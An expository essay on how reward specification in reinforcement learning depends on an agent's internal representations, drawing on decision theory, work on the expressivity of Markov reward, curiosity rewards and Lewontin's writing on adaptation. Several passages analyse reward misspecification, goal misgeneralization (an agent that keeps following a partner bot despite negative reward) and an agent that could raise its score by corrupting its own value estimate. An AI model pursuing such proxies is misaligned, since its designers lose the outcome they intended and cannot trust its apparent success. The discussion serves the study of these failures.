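# How reward specification depends on a learned agent's internal representations

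## Tasks, rewards and internal representations

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from numerical scores called rewards. The agent's designers write a rule that assigns rewards to what happens, rather than specifying the right action for every situation. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that its actions bring in more reward. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) gives typical examples: +1 for winning a game of chess and −1 for losing, −1 for every time step a robot remains in a maze, and +1 for each empty can a recycling robot collects.

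Each of these rules refers to something in the world, such as a position on a board or a can, so the rules seem to describe tasks that any agent could take on, whatever its sensors and memory. A task is agent-independent if its statement mentions nothing about the perception, memory or reasoning of the agent that performs it. Researchers disagree about how far the tasks of trained agents fit that description. For example, a can-collecting robot perceives cans only through its camera, and the reward that its builders manage to compute may concern the camera image or some quantity in the robot's memory instead of the can.

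### The agent and its environment

The agent and its environment, which is everything outside the agent, take turns. The environment state w is the environment's full condition at a given moment. When the agent chooses an action a, the environment moves to a new state that depends on the old state, the action and usually chance. The environment also sends the agent an observation o, which is whatever reaches the agent through its sensors or inputs, and the agent chooses again. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, and training changes that rule.

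Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change at will as outside the agent and part of its environment. By this rule, a robot's motors, arm and battery all belong to the environment. In their recycling robot example, the environment's state consists only of the battery's charge level, high or low.

A single reward scores one step. The agent's job is to maximise the return, which adds up the rewards still to come and usually counts later ones for less:

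G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, calculate that at γ = 0.95 a reward of 0.7 counts for about 0.42 if it is ten steps away and just over 0.004 if it is a hundred steps away. The discount is part of the task, because discounting a reward for reaching a goal also rewards reaching it sooner. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field, calculates that at γ = 0.99 a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs fifteen steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs seventeen. Since most steps involve chance, the usual measure of a policy is its expected return, the average over possible outcomes.

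### Acting on an internal representation

In the simplest formal setting, the Markov decision process, the agent observes the environment state itself. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) adopts this standard assumption, so the agent has to learn only how states lead to one another and what reward each gives. Few physical agents can observe their state directly. In Murphy's example, an image of a door could come from many different places, each of which calls for a different action. This harder setting is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.

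An agent in that position does better if it can use its history h, the full record of its observations and actions so far. The record grows without limit, so practical agents keep a digest of it. This digest is the agent's internal representation z (many papers say "agent state"), and the agent updates it at each step from the old z, the action just taken and the new observation:

z′ = U(z, a, o′)

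The policy takes z as its input. Whatever the environment state may be, it can affect the agent's choice only by way of z.

The ideal z is the belief state, which gives the probability of every possible w given the history. An agent with a correct model of its environment could in principle compute the belief state by Bayes' rule, and this z would keep everything in the history that matters for choosing well. Murphy calls the computation "wildly intractable". Engineers instead use the last few camera frames, or a recurrent neural network, whose running memory is shaped by training. *Bootstrap Latent-Predictive Representations for Multitask Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes how to train such a memory by making the network predict statistics of future observations. Some agents also contain a world model, which predicts how things are and what will follow from actions. A latent variable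 is a quantity in the world model that the agent infers but never observes, such as the contents of an opaque bottle.

Two agents in the same environment can represent different variables. Abel imagines a hiker returning to camp, who could represent the forest pace by pace or use only six abstract states, including a few regions of woodland, the bridge and the camp. The six states are enough for getting back, but they leave out the weather, so a hiker who represented only those states could not take it into account.

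### What a reward function can read

When the agent observes everything, the environment state, the observation and the internal representation coincide, so authors usually write all three as s. A reward written R(s, a) is then unambiguous. Under partial observation the three differ, and a reward function can take as input the environment state, the current observation, the history, or the internal representation z.

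Suppose a laboratory robot has to fetch water. Water is in 90% of the bottles on shelf A and 60% of those on shelf B. The rest hold a clear solvent that looks identical to water through the robot's camera. Shelf A is further away, and walking there reduces the reward by 0.1, while walking to shelf B carries no penalty. The robot makes only one trip, so discounting doesn't affect the reward.

Suppose the reward function reads the environment state and gives 1 if the liquid really is water. Shelf A is then worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average and shelf B is worth 0.6, so the best policy goes to A. If a technician tests each bottle and types in the result, trips to A will get more reward on average, and training can move the policy towards A even though every bottle looks the same to the robot. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling et al., 2022) allows for this in its formal treatment of goals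 by giving the designer a separate stream of observations, so the designer may see more than the agent does.

Now suppose the reward is computed from the camera image and equals 1 if the image shows a bottle of clear liquid. Every bottle on either shelf meets this condition. Shelf A yields 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 and shelf B yields 1.0, so the best policy goes to B, where four bottles in ten hold solvent. More training or better planning would not help, because going to B maximizes the image-based reward.

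A reward function that reads the history has more information than one that reads only the current observation. *Descriptive History Representations* (2025) defines reward from the outset as a function of everything the agent has observed and done. A single frame often cannot show whether the agent has succeeded. Murphy describes MineCLIP, a learned reward model for the video game Minecraft, which compares the last several frames with a written goal such as shearing a sheep for wool. In the water case, the earlier frames show which shelf the bottle came from. A designer who knows the stock could assign rewards of 0.9 for clear liquid from A and 0.6 for clear liquid from B, and would get back the values 0.8 and 0.6 without anyone opening a bottle, but only until somebody restocks the shelves.

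The remaining option is to define the reward on z. Suppose the reward is the robot's own probability that the bottle in its gripper holds water. If the robot has the right probability for each shelf, shelves A and B are again worth 0.8 and 0.6. But suppose the robot no longer remembers which shelf the bottle came from by the time it holds it, and so assigns every bottle a probability of 0.75, which is right on average if it visits the two shelves equally often. Shelf A is then worth 0.65 and shelf B 0.75, so B has the higher value under the same reward function. If the robot's z contained no variable for water, the designer could not write this reward function.

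Standard accounts also differ on where the reward computation belongs. Sutton and Barto always place it outside the agent, "because it defines the task facing the agent", though they grant that in animals and robots it presumably happens inside the body. Legg and Hutter make reward part of the signal that the environment sends, so fully defining the environment also fixes the goal. In one of Murphy's diagrams, the agent computes its own rewards by comparing z with an internal goal. The formalism doesn't require a designer to mention z when the reward comes from outside, but the reward in Murphy's diagram is undefined until someone specifies what z contains.

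### Three things that "the task" can mean

The designer's goal is what the people who build the agent want to happen. For the robot, that is water on the laboratory bench. The training reward is the number that the training process computes and uses to change the agent. The learned objective is whatever the trained agent's choices aim at, if anything. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) make nearly the same distinction between an ideal objective, a design objective and a revealed objective, the one that best describes what actually happens. They do not expect a unique revealed objective, because on their definition a system's behaviour can fit several goals at once, and which goals it fits depends on the setting.

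The image reward differs from the designer's goal because it rewards the agent for solvent during training. AI safety researchers call this misspecification. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) describes it, in terms borrowed from Ortega and Maini, as a gap between what the designer intended and what they implemented.

An agent can also learn an objective that differs from the training reward when the reward is correct. Shah and colleagues report on an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every episode, often alongside an expert bot that visited them correctly. The reward depended only on the agent's own visits. When the experimenters swapped in a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still followed it and accumulated negative reward, although it could observe its past rewards. Its behaviour before the swap fits both "visit the spheres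 in the right order" and "follow the partner", but its behaviour afterwards fits only the second. The same could happen with the water robot. After training on the image reward, it might seek clear liquid, shelf B, or bottles of a certain shape, all of which lead to the same trips as long as nobody moves the bottles.

Some formal models do not separate the training reward from the agent's learned objective. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses one reward function to represent the designer's preferences and a second, a proxy that approximates the first, as the function the agent optimises. This model is a fair idealisation of a planner that takes a reward function as its input. Applied to a trained agent, it assumes that the training reward and the learned objective are the same.

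### Three questions

Asking whether a task depends on the agent's internal representation therefore means asking three questions, which need not have the same answer.

One question is whether the designer can state the task without mentioning the agent. This applies to the designer's goal and to the training reward as a formal statement of that goal. "Put a bottle of water on the bench" doesn't mention a camera or memory, and anyone who doubts that tasks in general can be stated this way would need to give an example of one that can't. The reward hypothesis, which holds that maximising expected cumulative reward captures everything we mean by goals, is only partly relevant because it doesn't specify what the reward function takes as input.

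The designer's sentence could be a good statement of the task and still misdescribe the learned objective, which is what the trained agent pursues. Suppose the technician's reward has taught the robot to go to A, and nothing in the robot's z distinguishes water from solvent. "It is fetching water" and "it is fetching clear liquid from shelf A" then both predict where the robot will go.

And does a reward so written produce what the designer wants, once a particular agent has trained on it? *RDA* (2026), a paper on automating reward design, turns this into a formula. The designer should pick the reward function R that maximises

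S(L(E, R), I)

where E is the environment, L is the learning algorithm, L(E, R) is the policy that comes out of training, and S scores how well that policy's behaviour matches the designer's instruction I. The learning algorithm is one of the terms. Take a robot that tries each shelf once, under the technician's accurate reward, and from then on keeps to whichever trip paid more. It settles on A only if its bottle from A was water and its bottle from B was solvent, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The other 64% of the time it ends up at B.

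*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a position paper, criticises the field for modelling environments more than agents. The discussion below starts with the case for defining tasks by the environment, independently of the agent, and then turns to objections. One, rooted in debates over biological adaptation, is that an environment poses a problem only if there is an agent to have it. Others are that an agent can train on a reward without aiming at it, that some objectives are defined inside a world model, and that the most useful reward for a limited agent depends on its limits. The discussion then covers the practical questions of what a reward function should take as input and how to tell what a trained agent is optimising.

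## Can every task be stated without mentioning the agent?

If tasks are agent-independent in the strongest sense, a designer can always specify both the goal and the training reward without referring to how the agent perceives, remembers or reasons. This view doesn't cover what the agent will aim at after training. Work in decision theory and reinforcement learning gives the view considerable support, but a few kinds of objective, including curiosity, look like counterexamples.

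### Scoring an agent from outside

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, put the view into a simple mathematical form. They describe an agent by a function f that takes everything the agent has perceived so far and returns its next action. An environment E consists of a set of states, a rule for moving from one state to the next, and a filter that determines what the agent perceives. Running f in E produces a history of environment states, effects(f, E). A utility function U gives every such history a number, and the value of the agent is

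V(f, E) = U(effects(f, E))

The agent's perceptions and memories can affect this score only through its actions. Russell and Subramanian regard U as "external to the agent and its environment" and as defining the problem the designer has to solve. An agent may contain an explicit copy of U but doesn't have to. For the robot that fetches water, U could be 1 for every history that ends with water on the laboratory bench and 0 for all others. The same U would score a robot with a better camera, or a person. A designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will face can average V over the candidate environments, weighted by their probabilities.

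The scheme also copes with bounded agents, which cannot work out the best action in time. One of the examples in the paper is a machine that reads the address on each piece of mail and jams if it has not chosen a bin before the next piece arrives. Russell and Subramanian put the deadline into the utility function, because it concerns what an action is worth before and after a certain moment. Suppose the machine can run procedures with expected quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. If the deadline falls at six seconds, the machine should run the procedure of quality 0.5, since the best one finishes too late. A machine twice as fast completes the 0.7 procedure in 3.5 seconds and should run that instead. The hardware determines which program is best, but U is the same for both machines. (Whether U is also the best reward for training a limited agent is a separate question.)

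This U still differs from a training reward because it scores whole histories, while reinforcement learning usually needs a number at every step that depends only on what has just happened.

### From preferences to rewards

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling and colleagues work out exactly when a goal can take that form. They define a goal without numbers, as a preference between probability distributions over histories of observations and actions. The environment is not part of this definition. It only determines which histories can occur and how likely they are under each policy, so a designer could have the goal before knowing anything about the laboratory.

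The histories can contain either the agent's observations or the designer's. Only histories of the designer's observations fully support stating a task independently of the agent, because a preference over the agent's observations depends on which sensors the agent has.

Bowling and colleagues prove that five axioms are necessary and sufficient for a step-by-step reward to reproduce such a preference. Four of them are von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms of expected utility.

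Completeness requires the designer to prefer one of any two distributions or be indifferent between them. Someone who is indifferent between an apple and a banana meets this requirement, but someone who finds justice and mercy impossible to compare does not. No reward function can represent that incomparability, since any two expected returns are either equal or unequal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* concludes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis can encode only goals that don't involve incomparability or incommensurability (the lack of a common scale for different values).

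Transitivity rules out cyclic preferences. If a designer prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no reward can match those preferences, because A's return would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

Independence requires that if A is at least as good as B, then a coin flip between A and any third outcome C is at least as good as a flip between B and C. Many engineering goals violate this. For example, a taxi company might want the highest expected fares, provided the expected safety margin does not fall below zero. Plan A brings in fares of 1 with a margin of 0. Plan B brings in 3 with a margin of −1, which the constraint forbids, so the company prefers A. Suppose each plan is then mixed half and half with a cautious plan C, which brings in nothing and has a margin of +1. The mixture with A earns 0.5 with a margin of 0.5. The mixture with B earns 1.5 with a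 margin of 0, which is allowed, so the company now prefers the mixture with B. A ranking by expected return could never reverse in this way, because mixing in C adds the same amount to both mixtures.

Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. The taxi company's preferences violate this too. Suppose A earns 2 and B earns 1, both with a margin of 0, and C has a margin of −1. Any mixture with a chance of C, however small, breaks the constraint and ranks below B, while pure A ranks above B, so no mixture is exactly as good as B. Continuity fails in the same way whenever a designer gives one value absolute priority over another.

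Researchers who want to keep such goals can use several reward numbers at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that, for any chosen set of deterministic policies, there is a reward function with enough dimensions to capture it. Bowling and colleagues accept that this is more expressive, but point out that it requires giving up at least one axiom. Giving up an axiom hardly matters for agent-independence, since a constraint on expected safety margins refers to the agent's reasoning no more than a single reward does.

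With these four axioms in place, a utility function u over histories exists whose expected value matches the designer's preferences. A reward then follows at once. If h is the history so far and t the latest step, pay the agent the change in utility:

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

The rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But each reward depends on everything that has happened, and Bowling and colleagues note that a bounded agent, or even a bounded observer, may be unable to compute it.

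Their own contribution, temporal γ-indifference, removes the dependence on the past. Take any two continuations A and B and put the same step t in front of both. The strength of the preference between them must shrink by a factor γ(t), which may depend on t but not on which continuations the designer is comparing:

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

If a preference satisfies all five axioms, its utility is a reward for the latest step plus the discounted utility of the rest. The preference also determines the discount factor, so the designer does not choose it separately.

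Risk aversion shows what goes wrong without this axiom. Suppose a designer scores a policy by its mean total reward minus λ times the variance of the total. The agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with mean 1.5 and variance 0.25, so it scores 1.5 − 0.25λ. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, so it scores 1. If λ is greater than 2, choosing the opposite is better, but it requires remembering the first reward. If the state does not record it, any ordinary reward function on states and actions has an optimal policy that ignores the first reward. Bowling and colleagues propose adding the missing information to the state.

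The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky documented that people's choices often violate the classical axioms. Bowling and colleagues answer that how well someone pursues a goal is distinct from whether they can express it rationally. That seems right for a designer willing to make their preferences consistent before writing a reward, but it does not help one who still finds two values incomparable after reflection. In both cases, the obstacle lies in the designer's preferences, not in the agent's internal representation.

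### A task that no reward over the given states expresses

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) starts with a designer, Alice, who already knows what she wants from an agent, Bob, and looks for a reward function that conveys it. Alice may know every detail of the environment, while Bob can model it only with a restricted set of functions, so she can understand the task in ways that Bob could not represent.

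Abel and colleagues consider three kinds of task. Alice can name a set of acceptable policies, rank policies from better to worse, or rank trajectories, which are the sequences of states and actions that a policy might produce. Either ranking may leave some pairs unranked. An example of the third kind is to reach a goal safely in under thirty steps or, failing that, a subgoal in under twenty. The reward must be Markov, meaning that it may depend on the current state, the action and the next state, but not on anything earlier.

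Each of the three kinds of task includes some that no Markov reward can express. The paper's simplest example has two states and two actions, and asks the agent to use a different action in each state. Swapping the names of the actions in one state turns this into "take the same action in both states", which is easier to follow.

Let the environment alternate between the two states whatever the agent does. Write V₁₂ for the value of the policy that takes action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second, and so on. Alice wants V₁₁ and V₂₂ to be the highest values. But for every Markov reward,

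V₁₁ + V₂₂ = V₁₂ + V₂₁

Both sides of the equation contain the reward for each action in each state exactly once, with the same discounts. If V₁₁ and V₂₂ both equal the maximum, then V₁₂ and V₂₁ must add up to twice the maximum. Neither can exceed the maximum, so both equal it, and the unwanted policies are as good as the wanted ones. Alice could instead require only that each acceptable policy beat each unacceptable one, but the equation rules that out too, because V₁₁ + V₂₂ would then be greater than V₁₂ + V₂₁. A reward that depends only on the state cannot distinguish any of the four policies, because they all pass through the same states and so get the same return.

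Larger environments have the same problem. In a grid where the state is the agent's position, no Markov reward singles out "always move in the same direction". A blog post about the result, also titled *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021), describes a robot that may circle a block in either direction. Whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way the robot was already going, which can't be determined from its position.

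To see how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting of several small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible, and the share grew as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Because these were random tasks in tiny environments, the shares are weak evidence about the tasks people actually give to agents. The paper also gives an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or proves that none exists. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm compares each acceptable policy with the unacceptable policies that differ from any acceptable policy in a single action, then solves the resulting linear inequalities.

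Another of their examples fails for a different reason. Alice accepts one policy and rejects another, but the two differ only in what they do in a state the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues respond that both policies lead to identical histories, so a preference between them is not a preference about outcomes. Russell and Subramanian's external measure could not separate them either, so a designer who cares what a robot would do in a fire has to include environments with fires in the average.

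### Adding memory to the state

The same-action task violates temporal γ-indifference because the value of the second action depends on the first. The fix is to redefine the state as the pair (current state, previous action) and set the reward to 1 whenever the agent repeats its previous action and 0 otherwise. The reward is then Markov, because it depends only on the new state and the current action. At every step after the first, the two acceptable policies receive 1 and the two unacceptable ones receive 0. Bowling and colleagues report that Abel and others resolved the original example in follow-up work with this kind of state construction.

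The technique is older than the theorem. *Rewarding Behaviors* attaches rewards to formulas of temporal logic, a language for statements about the order of events, and automatically adds the variables needed to check them. A later version is the reward machine, a small automaton that changes state as events happen and issues the rewards. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), an agent has to find equipment, then dig up gold or platinum, then reach a marketplace. The reward there is 1 for gold and 1.1 for platinum, and the machine's state records which one the agent has.

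*Reward Machines* (2020) notes that a machine with a single state can express any Markov reward. The same-action task needs three states: one for the start and one for each possible previous action. Because these machines are finite, they cannot keep an unlimited count of how often the agent has visited a place. A task that depends on such a count requires an external memory. This is a limit of one kind of notation, and a task such as "visit the shelf more often than the bench" can still be stated without mentioning anything inside the agent.

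The enlarged state leaves the task agent-independent because the memory it adds doesn't have to be the agent's. The previous action is part of the agent's behaviour, so an observer could record it. A reward machine running on the designer's computer could score the same-action task correctly even if the agent had no access to the machine.

Learning a task can still depend on what the agent observes or remembers. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) describes a reward for bringing coffee only if somebody asked for it earlier and has not yet received it. If the agent's state contains only current requests, an agent that treats the reward as Markov will behave suboptimally. One remedy is to show the agent the machine's state as an extra observation. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) explains that this makes the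 environment Markovian when the machine is exact. Without that observation, the agent needs its own memory for the coffee task. The same-action task needs no memory to perform, because an agent that always takes action 1 succeeds.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, an abridged version of the expressivity paper by Abel, Dabney and colleagues, suggests using the algorithms to check the chosen description of the state. If the algorithms find no reward, that description may be insufficient for learning the task. The full paper leaves open what Alice should do when she does not know how Bob represents the state.

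### Objectives that mention the agent

The designer could resolve every difficulty so far by describing the world or its history more fully. Hunger, curiosity and surprise are harder cases because they seem to be about the agent itself. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) distinguishes exogenous signals from endogenous ones. An exogenous signal, such as a point for each can collected, is defined without reference to any feature of the agent, so a designer can apply it uniformly to any agent. The definition of an endogenous signal refers to features of the particular agent that is optimising it.

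Hunger is an easy case because, as Gershman observes, a modeller can move it into the environment by redrawing the boundary around the agent, even though it looks internal. Sutton and Barto's boundary rule likewise places a robot's battery in its environment. The objective "keep the battery above 20%" refers to the robot's body, but not to its perception, memory or reasoning. If "battery" meant the robot's own estimate of its charge, the objective would be of a different kind. A robot with a faulty gauge could then satisfy it with an estimate of 60% while the battery was nearly empty.

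Curiosity is harder to move. In a common version, the agent encodes each observation o as a list of learned features φ(o). It predicts the features of the next observation o′ from the current features and its action, and its reward is the squared error of the prediction:

r = ‖φ(o′) − prediction‖²

Rewarding the agent for its error in predicting the features φ is meant to make it seek out what it has not yet learned to predict. Whether it does depends heavily on the features. Suppose a television shows a black or a white screen at random, and φ records the brightness as 0 or 1. The best possible prediction is 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25 at every step, however long the agent trains. A blank wall gives an error of 0 once the agent has learned it. An agent that has learned the rest of the building therefore earns the most reward by watching television. A second agent in the same building,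 with the same reward formula but features that leave out the screen, gets 0 from the television and has no reason to stay.

In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues put a television in a simulated maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random picture. The agent then took far longer to learn its way to the goal. Burda and some of the same colleagues later changed the agent's prediction target to the output of a fixed, randomly initialised neural network applied to the next observation. The observation completely determines that output, so chance events no longer guarantee an error. The reward still depends on the agent, because it falls as the agent's predictor improves.

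Other designers replaced the error with its rate of improvement. Gershman describes an earlier system by Oudeyer and colleagues that seeks out situations where it expects its squared error to fall. Such an agent would get no reward from the random television once its error had settled at 0.25. Pathak and colleagues dealt with noisy sensory input by having their agent predict actions instead. Exploration bonuses still depend on details inside the agent. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, the encoder used to compute the exploration bonus receives only the current observation, not the recurrent memory, so it gives two rooms that look alike the same encoding even if the agent's memory distinguishes them.

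A defender of agent-independence can fairly reply that curiosity is seldom what the designer wants. Abel and colleagues distinguish two roles of reward, defining the task and supplying "bread crumbs" that help an agent learn it. In Burda's maze, the designers wanted the agent to reach the goal, which is an agent-independent task, and the curiosity reward was a means to that end. On this view, the designer's goal is agent-independent, but the training reward can still mention the agent, and two agents may need different training rewards to reach the same goal.

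### Expected prediction error

Gershman's own proposal is a purer test, because he wants the agent to choose its own goals and offers a rule for choosing them. Suppose the agent is considering a goal g, which gives a reward of 1 in the goal state and 0 elsewhere. Let V be the expected discounted reward that the agent would actually obtain by pursuing g, and let V̂ be the agent's estimate of it. At each step the agent can compare what it now expects with what it expected a moment earlier:

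δₜ = Rₜ + γV̂(next state) − V̂(current state)

This prediction error is positive if things turn out better than the agent thought. Gershman scores a goal by the expected discounted sum of these errors. In that sum every intermediate estimate appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. Only the actual value and the initial estimate remain:

U = V − V̂

The derivation requires the estimate to stay fixed, or nearly so, while the errors are added up.

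Suppose the goal is one step away and γ is 0.8, so V = 0.8. An agent that estimates the value at 0.3 gets U = 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and one that estimates it at 0.8 gets U = 0. An agent that estimates it at 0.9 gets U = −0.1 and has a reason to avoid the goal. All three could follow the same route to the goal in the same environment.

Gershman points out that when the goal is already fixed, subtracting the estimate doesn't change which route is best, because it takes the same amount off every route. But when agents choose between goals, those with different estimates can choose different ones. Suppose goal A is worth 0.8 and goal B is worth 0.6. An agent that estimates them at 0.3 and 0.6 scores A at 0.5 and B at 0, so it chooses A. Another that estimates them at 0.8 and 0.2 scores A at 0 and B at 0.4, so it chooses B. No ranking of the two goals by what they are worth in the environment would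 produce both choices.

Gershman presents this mainly as a theory of how people pick their goals. He cites an experiment in which some pencils hung within children's reach and others required a jump. Most children who were told to fetch a pencil took an easy one, while those invited to make a game of it preferred to jump. This result is consistent with an agent that seeks outcomes it cannot yet predict, but also with other accounts of play. The paper reports no new experiments, and Gershman says that the framework is not yet a fully worked-out practical algorithm. The framework is relevant to agent-independence conceptually, because it provides a well-defined objective whose value cannot be computed from the environment alone.

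Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-centric learning*, go further and propose a reward on the agent's store of knowledge. Their agent keeps a library Z of reusable representations, for instance small programs for playing melodies, and can combine, prune or alter them. The reward measures how many different libraries the agent could reliably turn its present one into, in bits:

H(Z′ | Z) − H(Z′ | Z, changes made)

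Z′ is the library after the changes, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The agent considers the mix of changes that makes the difference largest. If each of four possible changes always produces a different library, the reward is 2 bits. If the result is random whatever the agent does, the reward is 0. The world outside the agent does not appear in the formula. Zhou and colleagues intend this reward for one part of the agent, while another part uses the library to earn ordinary task rewards.

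### Moving the agent's features into the environment

The general reply to these cases is that a modeller can add the relevant features of the agent to the environment state, which makes the objective a function of the state again. For expected prediction error, the enlarged state is the pair (w, V̂), where w is the old environment state. For curiosity, it contains w together with the agent's features and predictor. For Zhou and colleagues, it contains the library. The agent's learning rule becomes part of the rule by which the environment changes. Gershman himself states that any decision problem of his kind can be rewritten in this way. He keeps the two levels apart largely for computational reasons, since an agent that has settled on a goal can plan in a much smaller state space.

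Under this reply, a reward function still exists, standard algorithms still apply to it, and Bowling and colleagues' axioms can be tested on histories of the enlarged state as on any others. If the thesis is only that every coherent objective has a reward function that expresses it, then hunger, curiosity and expected prediction error are not counterexamples.

But the original thesis was stronger. Russell and Subramanian's U scores a robot, a better robot and a person by one standard, so we can use it to tell which of them does the job best. We can't use expected prediction error this way. The agent that scored 0.5 and the agent that scored 0 did equally well in the world, and the first scored higher only because its estimate was worse. Once the estimate is a state variable, the score can also rise without any change in the world. An agent whose estimate slipped from 0.8 to 0.3 would gain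 0.5. Gershman argues that his objective discourages such self-deception, because an agent that learns slowly to keep its errors large will also collect less value. His argument concerns long-run incentives and doesn't make the score comparable between agents.

"Maximise the true value minus your own estimate" can serve as a single statement of the task for all agents that have value estimates, much as "go home" sends each person to a different address. It has no meaning for an agent built without a value estimate. Whoever computes the reward must also look inside each agent and find the right variable, a problem that becomes more serious for utilities over the latent variables of a world model.

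The designer also cannot avoid looking inside the agent by writing the estimate as a function of the agent's history. Two agents might each start with an estimate of 0, pursue the goal once, and obtain a return of 0.8. One moves its estimate halfway to the return, to 0.4, and the other moves it all the way, to 0.8. Their histories are identical, but their scores for the same goal are now 0.4 and 0. Each agent's scores can be written as a function of its history, but the function differs between the two agents because it includes the agent's learning rule.

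Some goals concern what happens inside the agent. For example, a hospital may want a robot that retains no images of its patients. If the robot stores pictures as files, the hospital can treat the disk as part of the environment and require that it contain none of these images. But if the robot's memory is a neural network, someone has to define which patterns in it count as an image of a patient, and that definition may not apply to another network.

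Abel and colleagues also prove that, even when several environments have the same states and actions, a task may be expressible by some reward in each of them but by no single reward in all of them. They conclude that Alice must know precisely which environment Bob will inhabit. Once Bob's features, estimates and learning rule count as part of that environment, she has to know those as well.

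## The argument from adaptation: does the environment pose the problem in advance?

Russell and Subramanian score an agent from outside, starting with an environment and then determining which agent does well in it. Biologists often describe evolution in the same order: water makes swimming a problem, and natural selection then favours animals that swim better. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin argued that this order is wrong, because nothing about the water makes swimming a problem until some animal lives there. Training also shapes an agent by strengthening whatever scores well, so his argument might apply to designed tasks too. If it does, a designer could not fully state a goal or a training reward before knowing the agent. The objective the agent learns is a separate question.

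### What adaptation presupposes

Lewontin's first premise in *Adaptation* (1978) is that every explanation by adaptation needs a problem that exists before its solution. He draws this from what the word implies. A locksmith adapts a key to a lock by cutting and filing it, so the lock must exist before the key. Likewise, if birds adapted to flight, flight must have been a problem before there were birds.

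A species' ecological niche is the place it fills. A description of a niche covers temperature and other physical conditions, the available food, the predators and the organism's own behaviour. Lewontin's second premise is that, without organisms, the world can be divided into niches in infinitely many ways. No animal lays eggs, crawls along the ground and eats grass, so the niche of a grass-eating snake is empty, although plenty of snakes live in grass. Anyone can invent more empty niches by adding further specifications. Twenty yes-or-no features already give 2²⁰ descriptions, just over a million, and each new feature doubles the number. If all of these are problems waiting for a solution, then saying that snakes evolved to solve one of them doesn't explain why they solved that one. Lewontin concludes that the concept of a niche explains nothing unless there is some natural way to divide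 up the world.

He illustrates the difficulty with the probes that looked for life on Mars. The designers could not describe a Martian niche, so they used one from Earth, a nutrient broth suited to microorganisms. When Martian soil fell into the broth, it rapidly gave off carbon dioxide and then did nothing more. The experiment could not show whether some very unusual organism had grown quickly and poisoned itself or the soil had set off an unexpected chemical reaction.

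The third premise is that organisms select and alter the surroundings that matter to them. The phoebe, a small bird, builds its nest with dried grass, so the supply of dried grass is part of its niche. In *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution* (1983), Lewontin adds the example of a tree with stones at its base. Only the bark is part of a woodpecker's environment, and only the stones are part of the environment of a thrush, which breaks snail shells on them. Breaking shells became a problem for thrushes only when they evolved into birds that eat snails. Organisms also change their surroundings physically. White pines in New England cast so much shade that their own seedlings cannot grow beneath them, so hardwoods replace them.

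These premises lead to a dilemma. If niches exist before organisms, there are too many of them to explain anything. If niches are defined only by the organisms living in them, every species already fits its niche and there is no adaptation left to explain. Lewontin considers a way out proposed by the biologist Leigh Van Valen, who held that the environment keeps getting worse for existing species and that natural selection only helps them keep up. His evidence was that, within a group of related organisms, older species are no less likely to die out than newer ones. Lewontin objects that this describes small adjustments to existing ways of life and cannot explain the start of new ones, such as when animals first came to live on land.

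Lewontin does not conclude that adaptation is an illusion. He accepts that locomotion in water is "a real problem" which many unrelated lineages have solved in much the same way. Fish, whales, penguins and sea snakes all have flattened fins, flukes, paddles or bodies. This concession narrows his argument considerably, because the problem arises for every animal of a certain size that moves through water, whatever its species. But the problem still depends on there being such animals. Lewontin points out in the 1983 essay that bacteria are so small that gravity hardly affects them, while the random jostling of molecules, which large animals never notice, affects them a great deal.

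### Two pairs of equations

Lewontin summarises the disagreement in two pairs of equations. The first represents the view he rejects:

dO/dt = f(O, E)

dE/dt = g(E)

O stands for the organism, E for its environment and t for time, so dO/dt and dE/dt are the rates at which organism and environment change. The function f gives the organism's evolution, which depends on what the organism is already like and on its environment. The function g gives the environment's change, which depends on the environment alone. Lewontin's replacement leaves the first equation as it is and alters the second:

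dE/dt = g(O, E)

The environment's change now depends on the organism as well.

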